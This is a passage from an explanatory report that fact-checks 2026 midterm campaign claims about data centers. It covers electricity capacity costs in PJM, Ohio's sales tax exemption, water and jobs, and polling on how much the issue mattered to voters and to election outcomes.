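The price in force during the campaign was more than eleven times the price two years earlier. Price caps limited how much any new demand could add, so data centers' falling share doesn't mean they mattered less each year. Without an agreement between PJM and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, the 2026/27 total would have been $3.2 billion, or 20 percent, higher, Utility Dive reported. Shapiro's opponent attacked him for welcoming data centers, but Shapiro had also limited what they could add to bills.

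The monitor's estimates compare the actual grid with a hypothetical one without data centers. They probably overstate the long-run effect, because with less demand some plants would have closed or never opened, leaving capacity scarcer than the comparison assumes. The auction totals also overstate what customers pay, because some utilities that own plants or have separate contracts don't pay the auction price for all their capacity.

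Most of the cost comes from data centers that didn't exist when PJM held the auctions. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt data centers that could be running by the delivery year accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion, according to Utility Dive. So an ad that blames higher bills on a finished data center nearby may be wrong about which data centers are responsible. If developers cancel some of the projects, customers will have paid to keep power plants available for data centers that never opened.

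### One household in Ohio

A household that draws 3 kilowatts when demand on the grid peaks, roughly an air conditioner and a few appliances on a hot afternoon, needs 0.003 megawatts of capacity. The 3 kilowatts is an assumption, not a measured average. At $329.17 per megawatt-day, that capacity costs 99 cents a day, or $29.63 over 30 days. In 2024/25, 30 days would have cost $2.60.

If 45 percent of the 2026/27 charge is due to data centers, they add about $13 a month. The actual figure should be a little lower, because data centers themselves pay some of the extra charges. It would be lower still for a customer whose supplier had locked in a cheaper price, and higher for a large house with electric cooling in every room. The $13 excludes the cost of power lines and any effect on the price of the electricity itself.

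Ohio's average monthly electricity bill was $155.65 in June 2026, according to another PolitiFact fact-check, *Sherrod Brown blames HB 6 for electric bill spike* (Abernethy, 2026). It was about $89 in October 2019. On these numbers, data centers' effect on capacity prices accounts for 8 or 9 percent of the bill and about a fifth of the increase since 2019. A household would notice that, but most of the increase has other causes.

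On July 1, Brown had instead blamed an increase of $663 a year on House Bill 6, a 2019 law that subsidized failing power plants and led to a major bribery scandal. Husted had championed the law, though prosecutors never charged him. Noah Dormady, an Ohio State University professor who was an expert witness in the bribery trial, told Abernethy it was "irresponsible" to blame the law for the whole increase. He pointed to demand from data centers, price gouging by suppliers in Ohio's retail auctions, and energy costs driven up by the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Brown's ads about data centers therefore had better support than his claim about House Bill 6, although data centers were only one of the causes Dormady named.

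### Why national figures look milder

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, studies retail electricity prices, which are what customers pay. In the lab's 2026 update, average US prices were only 3 percent higher than in 2019 after inflation, according to Utility Dive. Nearly all of that increase came in 2025, when prices rose 2.6 percent. Before adjusting for inflation, residential prices had risen 33 percent since 2019, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones.

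The lab also found that from 2019 to 2025 retail prices rose little or even fell in many states with large new sources of demand, according to Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026). This is the industry's best evidence that data centers need not raise bills. The lab also points to other causes of higher bills, including equipment costs, an aging grid and clean energy requirements.

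The lab and the market monitor measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. The lab averaged retail prices over years that mostly came before June 2025, when PJM's capacity price jumped. The monitor studied one region and one component of the bill, and some of the prices it analyzed won't take effect until 2028. Several PJM states saw large price increases in 2025, Axios reported, and many of the biggest proposed projects nationwide had yet to connect to the grid. The lab's results are good evidence that data centers had not raised bills across the country by 2025, but much weaker evidence about bills in Ohio in the summer of 2026.

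It's also hard to tell what caused an increase from its size. Between March 2021 and March 2026, residential electricity prices rose 94 percent in the District of Columbia and 74 percent in Maryland, both in PJM, according to the federal data that McCullough cites. They also rose 73 percent in Maine and 58 percent in New York, which are outside PJM. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University white paper, lists grid repairs, extreme weather, wildfires and natural gas prices as factors, along with growing demand.

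Some politicians went far beyond the evidence. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said bills near large data centers had risen as much as 267 percent in five years. That number came from a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices at particular points on the grid, and PolitiFact rated her statement Mostly False. Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, claimed increases of 30 to 40 percent. PolitiFact found no evidence for this, though it cited a 2025 study that projected increases of 8 percent nationwide by 2030 and 25 percent in places such as Virginia.

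Ads that blamed data centers for rising bills without giving a number were less likely to be wrong, at least in PJM. Gina Hinojosa in Texas, Mary Peltola in Alaska and Byron Donalds in Florida made the same accusation in states outside PJM, where the monitor's estimates don't apply. The claim may still be true there, but it needs separate evidence.

### What the ratepayer protection pledge requires

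The first seven companies signed the ratepayer protection pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation for their data centers and to pay for all the infrastructure that delivers it, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity, TechInformed reported. Otherwise, if a utility builds lines and plants for a data center that later closes or uses less power than planned, other customers would be left with the cost. The companies also agreed to work with grid operators to make backup generation available in emergencies.

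The pledge is not legally binding. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, a law firm's summary, describes it as a voluntary industry commitment in place of new legal mandates. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls it non-regulatory. President Trump said the pledge would lower electricity costs but offered few details, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026). The promises would become enforceable if state regulators wrote them into utility rates.

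A company could keep every promise about its own costs and still raise other people's bills, because its demand can push up the price that PJM's auction sets for all customers. The commitment to bring new generation could prevent this if the new plants open at about the same time as the data centers. The July auction came four months after the signing, too soon for many new plants to appear, and data centers still accounted for 38 percent of the charges. Republicans such as Husted cited the companies' promises as an answer to higher bills, but the promised protection had not yet taken effect.

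### Did Husted give away $2.5 billion?

Brown made this accusation in several forms. In an ad he said Husted "gave away $2.5 billion", and in August he told Donaldson that Husted had "pushed the legislature" to grant the subsidies. On social media he said the money went to out-of-state corporations to get them to fill Ohio with 226 data centers, WVXU reported. (Counts of Ohio's data centers range from 80 in operation to about 240, depending on who is counting and what they include.)

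His number probably comes from a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which supports the industry. Signal Ohio's *Data centers have claimed $2.5 billion in tax breaks since 2017* reported the study's total for state and local tax breaks from 2017 to 2024. The total includes the state's sales tax exemption and job creation credits, and local property tax abatements, which usually cover 75 percent of the tax for 15 to 30 years. Local governments grant those abatements, so Husted couldn't have given them away.

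Most of the important decisions about the sales tax exemption also came before Husted became lieutenant governor in 2019. Republican legislators created it in 2013. Amazon, Meta and Google signed agreements with the state between 2014 and 2018, when John Kasich was governor, according to *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026), a cleveland.com article. The three companies account for roughly three quarters of Ohio's data center development. Their agreements cover any data center they build in the state and can last 40 years if each company invests $8 billion. Signal Ohio reported that the legislature relaxed the exemption's investment requirements in 2017.

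Husted did support the policy once in office. Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* credits him with a pivotal role in bringing several billion-dollar projects to Ohio and says he backed tens of millions of dollars in tax breaks. That is a small fraction of $2.5 billion. He had already left for the US Senate when Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal of the exemption in 2025.

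Brown could have used a larger number for the whole policy. The sales tax exemption cost the state $554.9 million in 2024 and almost $1.6 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. Local governments lost a further $166.8 million in sales tax in 2024. The state's tax department had forecast $136 million for 2025, but the forecasters had data from only a few companies. The agreements also have no upper limit, so the cost rose automatically as companies began spending billions on AI equipment.

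State records also show that officials expected the tax breaks to cost much less than they have. A development department spreadsheet listed a total commitment of $2.3 billion, including $600 million each for Google, Meta and Amazon over 40 years, according to Signal Ohio's *Ohio committed at least $2.3 billion in sales tax breaks*. The cleveland.com article describes the $600 million as an annual amount, which is almost certainly a mistake. The estimate assumed $8 billion in investment, and the state's 5.75 percent sales tax on that amount comes to $460 million in all. Local sales taxes could account for most of the rest. The spreadsheet included a warning that final costs could be "significantly higher". In 2025 alone, the exemption cost the state about two thirds of the supposed 40-year total of $2.3 billion.

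### What Ohio received in return

The companies did invest heavily. Amazon has committed to investing $23 billion in Ohio by 2030, according to JobsOhio, the state's development corporation. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation's *Economic Impact of Data Centers in Ohio* (2025) puts total private investment at well over $40 billion and concludes that governments got back about two dollars in tax revenue for every dollar of tax breaks.

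That ratio compares $2 billion to $3 billion in tax breaks with $5.2 billion in state and local taxes from 2017 to 2024. But most of those taxes were estimated, using a model of the state's economy, to come from suppliers and from businesses where workers spent their wages. The study's yearly figures for direct taxes add up to only about $1.2 billion, roughly half of what governments gave up. In 2024, only $260 million of the $1 billion in tax revenue was direct, WYSO (2025) reported. State and local governments lost $722 million that year to the sales tax exemption alone.

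The ratio also counts all of the industry's taxes as a return on the tax breaks, although some companies would have built in Ohio without them. *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?*, by the think tank Policy Matters Ohio, says that the 2025 exemption cost traditional public schools about $374 million, or $262 per student. That estimate rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that companies would have bought the same equipment in Ohio without the exemption and paid tax on it. To owe the state $1.6 billion, they would have had to buy about $27 billion worth in a year, and some of that spending would surely have gone to other states.

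Neither side can prove how many data centers the exemption attracted. The Chamber's study estimated that ending it would cost Ohio $500 million in tax revenue over five years, because companies would build elsewhere. But the study came out before the state disclosed the exemption's 2025 cost, so the estimate would need redoing with the new figures. Schools were also unlikely to receive the money, at least under the 2025 repeal. Legislators planned to use it partly for an income tax cut for people earning more than $100,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks*.

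DeWine has since paused the exemption for new deals, but the agreements with Amazon, Meta and Google remain in force. State Senator Kent Smith, a Democrat, said Ohio might have no way to repeal the tax break.

### Water

Data centers use water mainly for cooling. Some evaporate it to carry off heat, while closed-loop systems reuse the same water but usually need more electricity. Two buildings of the same size can therefore use very different amounts of water, so an average would be a poor estimate for the one in a particular town. The evidence on Ohio consists mostly of regional projections, which are much less useful than meter readings from each facility.

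A June 2026 study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce found that the state was in no danger of running out of water in the next four years if the data center industry grew, according to WYSU's *Ohio Chamber report says there's enough water for data centers* (2026). The Chamber, which had an interest in a reassuring answer, did the study in response to public concern.

Yet its report from the previous year was less reassuring about central Ohio, where many of the largest facilities are. It cited a state study projecting that demand would exceed supply 56 times by 2040, Signal Ohio reported. The region would need $350 million to $455 million in new water infrastructure over 15 years. Without it, water "may become a binding constraint on data center growth", according to the report. Both findings can be true, because a state can have plenty of water while one fast-growing area runs short, and the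 shortages may come after 2030. The projections include homes and other industries, so they don't show how much of the problem data centers would cause.

WYSU reported that wastewater may be a bigger concern in Ohio than water supply. When a cooling system evaporates water, salts and treatment chemicals become more concentrated in the remaining water, which must be treated before it goes back into a river.

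The complaint about water supply is more plausible in dry places such as southern New Mexico, where farmers were already short of water before Project Jupiter's developers asked for wells. It's less plausible as a general claim about data centers in states like Ohio.

### Jobs

The industry used jobs as an argument more than the ads did, though candidates complained in online posts about a lack of jobs, according to Brookings. Levy reported that Trump called the jobs "enormous".

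The two main estimates of construction jobs in Ohio are close. The Chamber's 2025 study counted about 19,500 construction and development jobs in 2024. The Cooper Center, a research group at the University of Virginia, counted around 22,300 short-term jobs, according to WYSU. Building trades leaders say their unions are growing faster than they have ever seen, according to Levy. The jobs at each site are temporary, but workers can move from project to project while the boom lasts.

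The Chamber's study counted about 17,300 permanent jobs, and the Cooper Center counted about 4,500. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The Chamber used a federal industry category that includes data processing and web hosting, and it acknowledged in the study that this is broader than data centers. The Cooper Center's researcher said the center's method gave lower numbers than earlier studies had.

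The companies' commitments fit the Cooper Center's lower estimate better than the Chamber's. Signal Ohio found that companies pledged an average of about 30 jobs per facility to get the sales tax exemption, excluding Amazon, which promised 1,058 jobs. Across the 179 data centers in the Chamber's study, the Cooper Center's total works out to 25 jobs per facility and the Chamber's to 97. The state also set a low minimum in Amazon's agreement, a payroll of $1.5 million a year, which would pay about 20 people at the industry's average wage of $76,000.

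The Chamber's study also cites an estimate of over $1 million in tax breaks for each direct job, but its own totals don't support a number that high. Dividing $2.5 billion by 17,300 permanent jobs gives about $145,000 per job, and using the Cooper Center's lower job count gives about $556,000. Critics who repeat the $1 million figure are probably overstating the cost, though even the lower figures are a lot to pay for one job.

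The industry's largest claim is that data centers support about 95,000 jobs in Ohio, including more than 58,000 at suppliers or at businesses where workers spend their pay. The model behind the estimate assumes no shortage of labor or materials. That is unrealistic in a construction boom, because hiring an electrician for a data center may leave another project without one.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
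|---|---|---|
| Data centers raise household electricity bills | Partly supported | Good evidence in PJM since mid-2025; little sign of a nationwide effect by then |
| Rich companies get large tax breaks for building them | Supported | The exemption cost Ohio almost $1.6 billion in 2025 |
| Husted "gave away $2.5 billion" | Partly supported | The amount is real and he backed the policy, but others enacted it and signed the largest deals |
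| Data centers use up water supplies | Partly supported | Plausible in dry or fast-growing areas; no statewide shortage expected in Ohio before 2030 |
| Data centers bring few lasting jobs | Supported | Companies typically promised about 30 permanent jobs per facility |
| Data centers bring "enormous" numbers of jobs | Partly supported | True of construction work while the boom lasts |

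## How much did data centers matter to voters?

By November 3 most voters agreed with the ads' conclusion, whether or not the ads were accurate. In exit polls, which survey people who have just voted (including early and mail voters), about three quarters opposed a data center in their own community. But in an October NBC News poll, only 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country.

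The two results measure opinion, which is the side a person takes on an issue, and salience, which is how much the issue affects that person's vote. For example, nearly everyone dislikes robocalls, but few people choose a senator because of them.

### What people thought of data centers

Gallup first asked about data centers between March 2 and March 18, 2026, when it surveyed people on whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Forty-eight percent strongly opposed it, another 23 percent somewhat opposed it, and only 7 percent strongly favored it (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* reported that 53 percent in the same survey opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

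Gallup (2026) found that 63 percent of Republicans, 74 percent of independents and 75 percent of Democrats opposed local data centers. The parties differed more in how strongly they felt, with 56 percent of Democrats strongly opposed compared with 39 percent of Republicans. Women (76 percent) were more likely than men (68 percent) to be opposed, while age and income made little difference.

The rise in opposition from 49 to 61 percent that PBS cited comes from two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The center asked people whether they supported or opposed new data centers in their area, first in February and March and again from June 16 to July 19. Support fell from 21 to 14 percent. The summer survey covered 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online, and had a margin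 of error of 3.5 percentage points. In that survey, opposition was highest among people under 30, at 70 percent, and lowest among those 65 and older, at 57 percent.

Gallup found 71 percent opposed to data centers in March, while Annenberg found 49 percent at about the same time. But Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed data centers, and a quarter still chose that answer in the summer. Among people who took a side, about 72 percent were opposed in Gallup's survey and 70 percent in Annenberg's. By the summer, that share had risen to about 81 percent in Annenberg's survey.

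Advertising probably explains little of this 12-point rise, because Annenberg finished its summer survey on July 19, when the surge in data center ads had only just begun. Campaigns seem to have picked up on an opinion that was already spreading.

Opposition also depended on how close the data center would be. *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Lundry's (2026) comparison of the year's surveys, cites a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. They split evenly on data centers nationally, 40 percent to 40 percent, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Many of those who opposed data centers in their own town therefore did not oppose them nationally. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings, only 14 percent were willing to live close to one.

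CNBC's October poll found that 63 percent opposed a nearby AI data center and 13 percent supported one, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Democrats were opposed by 80 percent to 4 percent. Even among people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, 40 percent opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home and 29 percent supported one.

The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that a Politico poll also found a gap between the parties' voters. Fifty-three percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Trump's. Both figures are lower than those in the other polls, perhaps because of the answer choices Politico offered.

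| Survey | When | Opposed to a local data center | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | 71% | 75% | 74% | 63% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June and July | 61% | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| CBS exit poll, in Lundry | November | 76% | 87% | 78% | 62% |

Republicans' opposition was almost the same in Gallup's March survey and the November exit poll, while Democrats' opposition was 12 points higher in November. The questions weren't identical, and people who vote differ from the public as a whole. Still, the comparison suggests that the campaign strengthened opposition more among Democrats than among Republicans.

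NBC's exit poll also put opposition at 76 percent. The television networks have long shared a national exit poll, so both networks were probably reporting the same finding. The AP Voter Poll, a separate survey, found about three quarters opposed, with majorities in both red and blue states. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported majorities opposed in cities, suburbs and rural areas, and big majorities opposed in every state with a closely fought Senate race.

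### How 3 percent and 56 percent can both be right

The dispute over how much data centers mattered began just before the election, when commentators used NBC's October poll to argue that the media had invented the "data center election." The day after the vote, the libertarian magazine Reason replied that it had been a data center election, because a majority in the exit polls called the issue a crucial or major factor.

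Voters could give only one answer in the October poll, so someone who cared most about prices and almost as much about data centers added nothing to the data center total. In NBC's exit poll, voters rated issues separately and could call every one crucial. Lundry reported that 23 percent called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major one, for a total of 56 percent.

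Other issues scored much higher on the same question:

| Issue | Crucial or major factor, NBC exit poll |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| War in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

These percentages add up to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues a crucial or major factor. An issue could easily get that rating without deciding anyone's vote. The main result was the same in the October poll and the exit poll, with data centers well behind the leading issues.

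A single-choice question can also understate how much data centers mattered. A voter who blamed them for a higher electricity bill might well have answered "cost of living". Reason magazine made this argument, noting that a plurality in the October poll chose cost-of-living issues and that voters' main worry about data centers was electricity prices. It also argued that 3 percent was notable for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024. That fairly describes how fast the issue grew, but 3 percent is still very small.

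Wording made a large difference too. TrueDot.ai, a polling firm, surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and randomly split them in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all. In that half, 33 percent said yes, and it asked only them how much.

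OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an obvious interest in a low number, but that can't easily explain a 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample. When a pollster asks how much something mattered, many people seem to assume it must have mattered somewhat. The exit poll's question was more like the one that produced 57 percent, so its 56 percent probably includes many voters who would have answered no if NBC had first asked whether data centers mattered to them at all.

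| Survey | What people had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% (AI) |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | The most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC exit poll | Whether the issue was a "crucial" factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether the issue was "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, yes-or-no question first | Whether data centers influenced their vote | 33% |
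| NBC exit poll | Whether the issue was a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | Whether data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |

The lowest estimate comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. So voters could want the government to act against an industry without basing their vote on it.

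In two separate surveys, about a quarter of voters rated data centers "crucial," the strongest answer available. These results are the most useful evidence of strong feeling, both because the answer was so strong and because the two surveys nearly agreed. Far fewer voters cared about data centers more than any other issue. A quarter of the electorate is more than enough to decide a close race, but many of these voters were surely already loyal to one party.

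The issue did become more prominent during the year. In September, 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December, according to polling by the progressive group Navigator Research cited in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026). It still ranked far below the cost of living and jobs. In TrueDot's survey, 10 percent wanted Washington to prioritize data centers in 2027, compared with 38 percent for the economy and 27 percent for grocery costs.

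### Republicans who opposed data centers and voted Republican

Republican voters illustrate the difference between opposing data centers and voting on the issue. CBS News reported that 62% of Republicans in its exit poll opposed a data center in their community, but that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

People could vote this way without ignoring their own views. Members of Congress don't approve building permits, so a voter could fight a local project at a county meeting and still support a Republican for the House. Many Republican candidates were also promising to restrict data centers by then. A Michigan voter who wanted a moratorium didn't have to leave the party, because Mike Rogers, its Senate nominee, had endorsed one.

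CBS News also says that opposition to data centers helped Democratic candidates, because most people who opposed the centers voted for them. The exit poll can't establish that, because 87 percent of Democrats opposed local data centers, and most of them would have voted for their party's candidates anyway. A better test would be to ask voters who switched parties why they did, or to compare similar districts where the issue was more and less prominent.

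Survey results also differ on whether voters trusted Democrats more on the issue. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The poll's sponsor, Climate Power, is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the subject. Navigator found in September that many people trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers. Both findings could be right, because Democrats could have a large lead among people who chose a party while many others chose neither.

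### Was it about bills and land?

Lundry argues that the 2026 election was about affordability and that data centers were the part of the problem voters could see. People can't vote directly on grocery prices, but they can try to stop a large building near their homes, especially if they expect it to raise their electricity bills.

Surveys give his view considerable support. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent said higher electricity bills, 15 percent said AI harms, 15 percent said strain on the power grid, and 13 percent said water use. Bills, the grid and water together drew more than three times as many answers as AI harms. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. Brookings cites a national figure of 77 percent for people who worried that data centers would increase their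 rates.

People were also under pressure from their electric bills, whatever the cause. Roughly 80 percent of those who had lived in the same home for three years told Consumer Reports that their bill had gone up, and one in five Americans said they had cut back on groceries to pay the bill.

But people who expect a data center to raise their bills don't necessarily oppose it for that reason. In April, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Harvard's Salata Institute, 2026), which features the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, reported that the biggest question for many Americans was how a data center might affect life in the community, ahead of how it might affect power bills.

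TrueDot's survey doesn't quite contradict this. Electricity bills were the most common worry, but more than three quarters of the answers were something else. TrueDot also asked in October, after months of ads about bills, while the Salata Institute published its findings before most of those ads ran. The ads may have led people who already disliked the idea of a data center for several reasons to name bills as their reason.

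Americans also grew more worried about AI's environmental impact. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 53 percent were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026). Concern about water and pollution can therefore help explain why Democrats opposed data centers more strongly, but it explains less well why most Republicans opposed them at all.

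### Was it about billionaires and power?

The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg saw data centers as a symbol of Silicon Valley's excesses. In a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, she said that billionaires were behind the projects, which fed into people's existing skepticism about Big Tech, and called the buildings "very symbolic of everybody's issues with AI".

According to Brookings, data centers would be a useful symbol because ordinary people can do little about how technology companies release AI products, but they can object when a data center seeks local permits and environmental approvals. A second Brookings article, *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), also calls data centers a symbol of people's frustration about AI.

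Like Lundry's, this explanation holds that people are angry about something they can't affect directly and direct that anger at data centers, which they can affect. Lundry thinks they are mainly angry about prices, Greenberg emphasizes billionaires, and Brookings includes both along with AI. Data centers would be a popular target under any of these explanations, so we can't tell from their popularity which one is right.

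Most of the direct evidence about distrust comes from conversations. Buchanan heard people in focus groups describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the facilities would expand surveillance or let technology companies collect more personal information. When someone explained that data centers also run GPS navigation and Netflix, participants replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centers were needed. William Lawrence, the Democrat who ran for the House in Michigan on the issue, said it united three-time Trump voters, environmentalists and nonvoters because none of them trusted Big Tech. Lawrence was trying to win those people's votes, so his account is hopeful.

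One survey result suggests that people wanted more control. In TrueDot's poll, 28 percent said that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited data centers themselves. People who felt ignored over a data center may have blamed the county board more than billionaires, though the ads about corruption and donors gave them a way to blame both.

### Was it about AI itself?

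David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that data centers were only part of the revolt and that Americans want a pause on AI development itself. He cites September polls by the Wall Street Journal and Politico as evidence that people of all political views favor a pause. He also cites CNBC's October poll to argue that most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, would support American AI companies pausing on their own until Congress acts, even with competition from China.

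Krueger, who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI's risks, has long-term goals that go well beyond the pause CNBC asked about. He wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium, and would enforce it by replacing the chips that train AI with chips that can only run approved models. A person could support a pause until Congress passes some rules and still want AI development to resume within a year.

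In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent of respondents and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, while 18 percent expected a positive one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas of life where more people expected AI to help than to harm.

But those views barely changed between the spring and the summer, while opposition to local data centers rose 12 points. A steady general fear of AI can't by itself explain that increase. It could still be one reason opposition was high to begin with, or why people were so ready to believe bad news about a proposed site.

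Annenberg's results by AI use are stronger evidence against Krueger's explanation. Of people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users, and the gap remained after Annenberg accounted for party, age, education and other differences. But 60 percent of the heaviest users opposed local data centers, almost as many as the 64 percent of nonusers. If people opposed data centers mainly because they feared AI, heavy users should have been far less opposed.

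CNBC found a similar pattern among MAGA supporters. About 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent favored a pause. But more MAGA supporters opposed a nearby data center than supported one. Given the 27 percent figure, "all political stripes" overstates the breadth of support for a pause, at least as CNBC asked the question.

Some evidence does support a version of Krueger's view. Navigator found that opinions of AI had become much less favorable between December and September, even though most people said they used it at least once a day. Annenberg's comparison covered a shorter period and used a different question, so it may have missed part of that decline. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works with Annenberg on the surveys, said even heavy users lost their optimism and became worried when asked about privacy,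 jobs or a data center nearby.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard young union members worry that AI would wipe out the careers they were just starting. But he told Newsweek that most voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about anything specific that AI had done. David Weigel had reached a similar conclusion in Semafor in August, pointing to anger over license plate cameras and children's use of social media. He thought voters wanted to slow technological change in general, and that neither party was running on a high-tech future anymore.

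This fits the surveys better than the claim that voters were demanding a pause on AI. It explains why someone could use a chatbot every day, want more regulation and oppose a nearby data center without seeing any contradiction. But it is hard to test because it is vague enough to fit nearly any result.

Krueger may well be right that most Americans would support some kind of pause, but he uses that support to explain an election. To show that voters were asking for a pause on November 3, he would need evidence that AI weighed heavily in their votes. When Cygnal asked voters what had driven their votes, 1 percent said AI.

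## Did the ads change how people voted?

Democrats won most of the races where data center ads were prominent, but they also won most other competitive races. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, counted 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats for the party by November 6 and called the result the biggest congressional landslide in half a century. In a year like that, it is easy to credit a winning candidate's ads with votes the candidate would have won anyway.

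### Who won

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham in one of the biggest surprises of the night. Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, where Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott; Ohio, where Amy Acton defeated Vivek Ramaswamy; and Georgia. In northeastern Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti beat Representative Rob Bresnahan, the target of one of the year's first data center ads.

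In the Intercept article *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) reports that the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all promised moratoriums and taken tougher positions than their Republican opponents. The contrast in Ohio was weaker than this suggests, because Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate, had also called for a moratorium.

*What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026), published the day after the election, listed seven Senate seats that Democrats had taken from Republicans: North Carolina, South Carolina, Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and Maine. Democrats had also gained the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada. In the five states that drew the most money for data center ads in the general election, Democrats won every Republican-held Senate seat and governorship on the ballot. Those offices were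 all in Texas and Ohio, as the other three states, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, had none. But Democrats also made gains in Maine, Iowa and Kansas, where campaigns spent much less on the subject.

Democrats probably held the governorships of Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan as well, and probably lost in Florida. Aronoff reported that if the party's leads held, 75 percent of the country would live in a state with a Democratic governor. States that already had one contain about 57 percent of the population, and the five that Democrats gained contain another 18 percent. That leaves little room for the loss of a large state, and a win in Florida would have added about 7 points. (A loss in Wisconsin could still have gone unnoticed in the total if Democrats gained a state of similar size.)

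Similar arithmetic suggests that Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate seat. Democrats held 47 seats before the election, counting the independents who sit with them, so seven gains would bring them to 54 only if they kept all their own seats, including Michigan. They could also have reached 54 by losing Michigan and gaining eight seats, but two days after the vote that was less likely.

| Race | Where the rivals stood on data centers | Winner |
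|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Brown attacked Husted, who didn't reply in ads | Brown (D) |
| South Carolina Senate | Andrews attacked Graham, who supported data centers | Andrews (D) |
| Texas governor | Hinojosa wanted a moratorium; Abbott froze grid connections | Hinojosa (D) |
| Ohio governor | Both supported a moratorium | Acton (D) |
| Pennsylvania governor | Each accused the other of favoring data centers | Probably Shapiro (D) |
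| Wisconsin governor | Both wanted companies to pay their own costs; neither wanted a moratorium | Probably Crowley (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Both supported a moratorium | Probably El-Sayed (D) |
| Florida governor | Both attacked data centers; only Jolly wanted a moratorium | Probably Donalds (R) |

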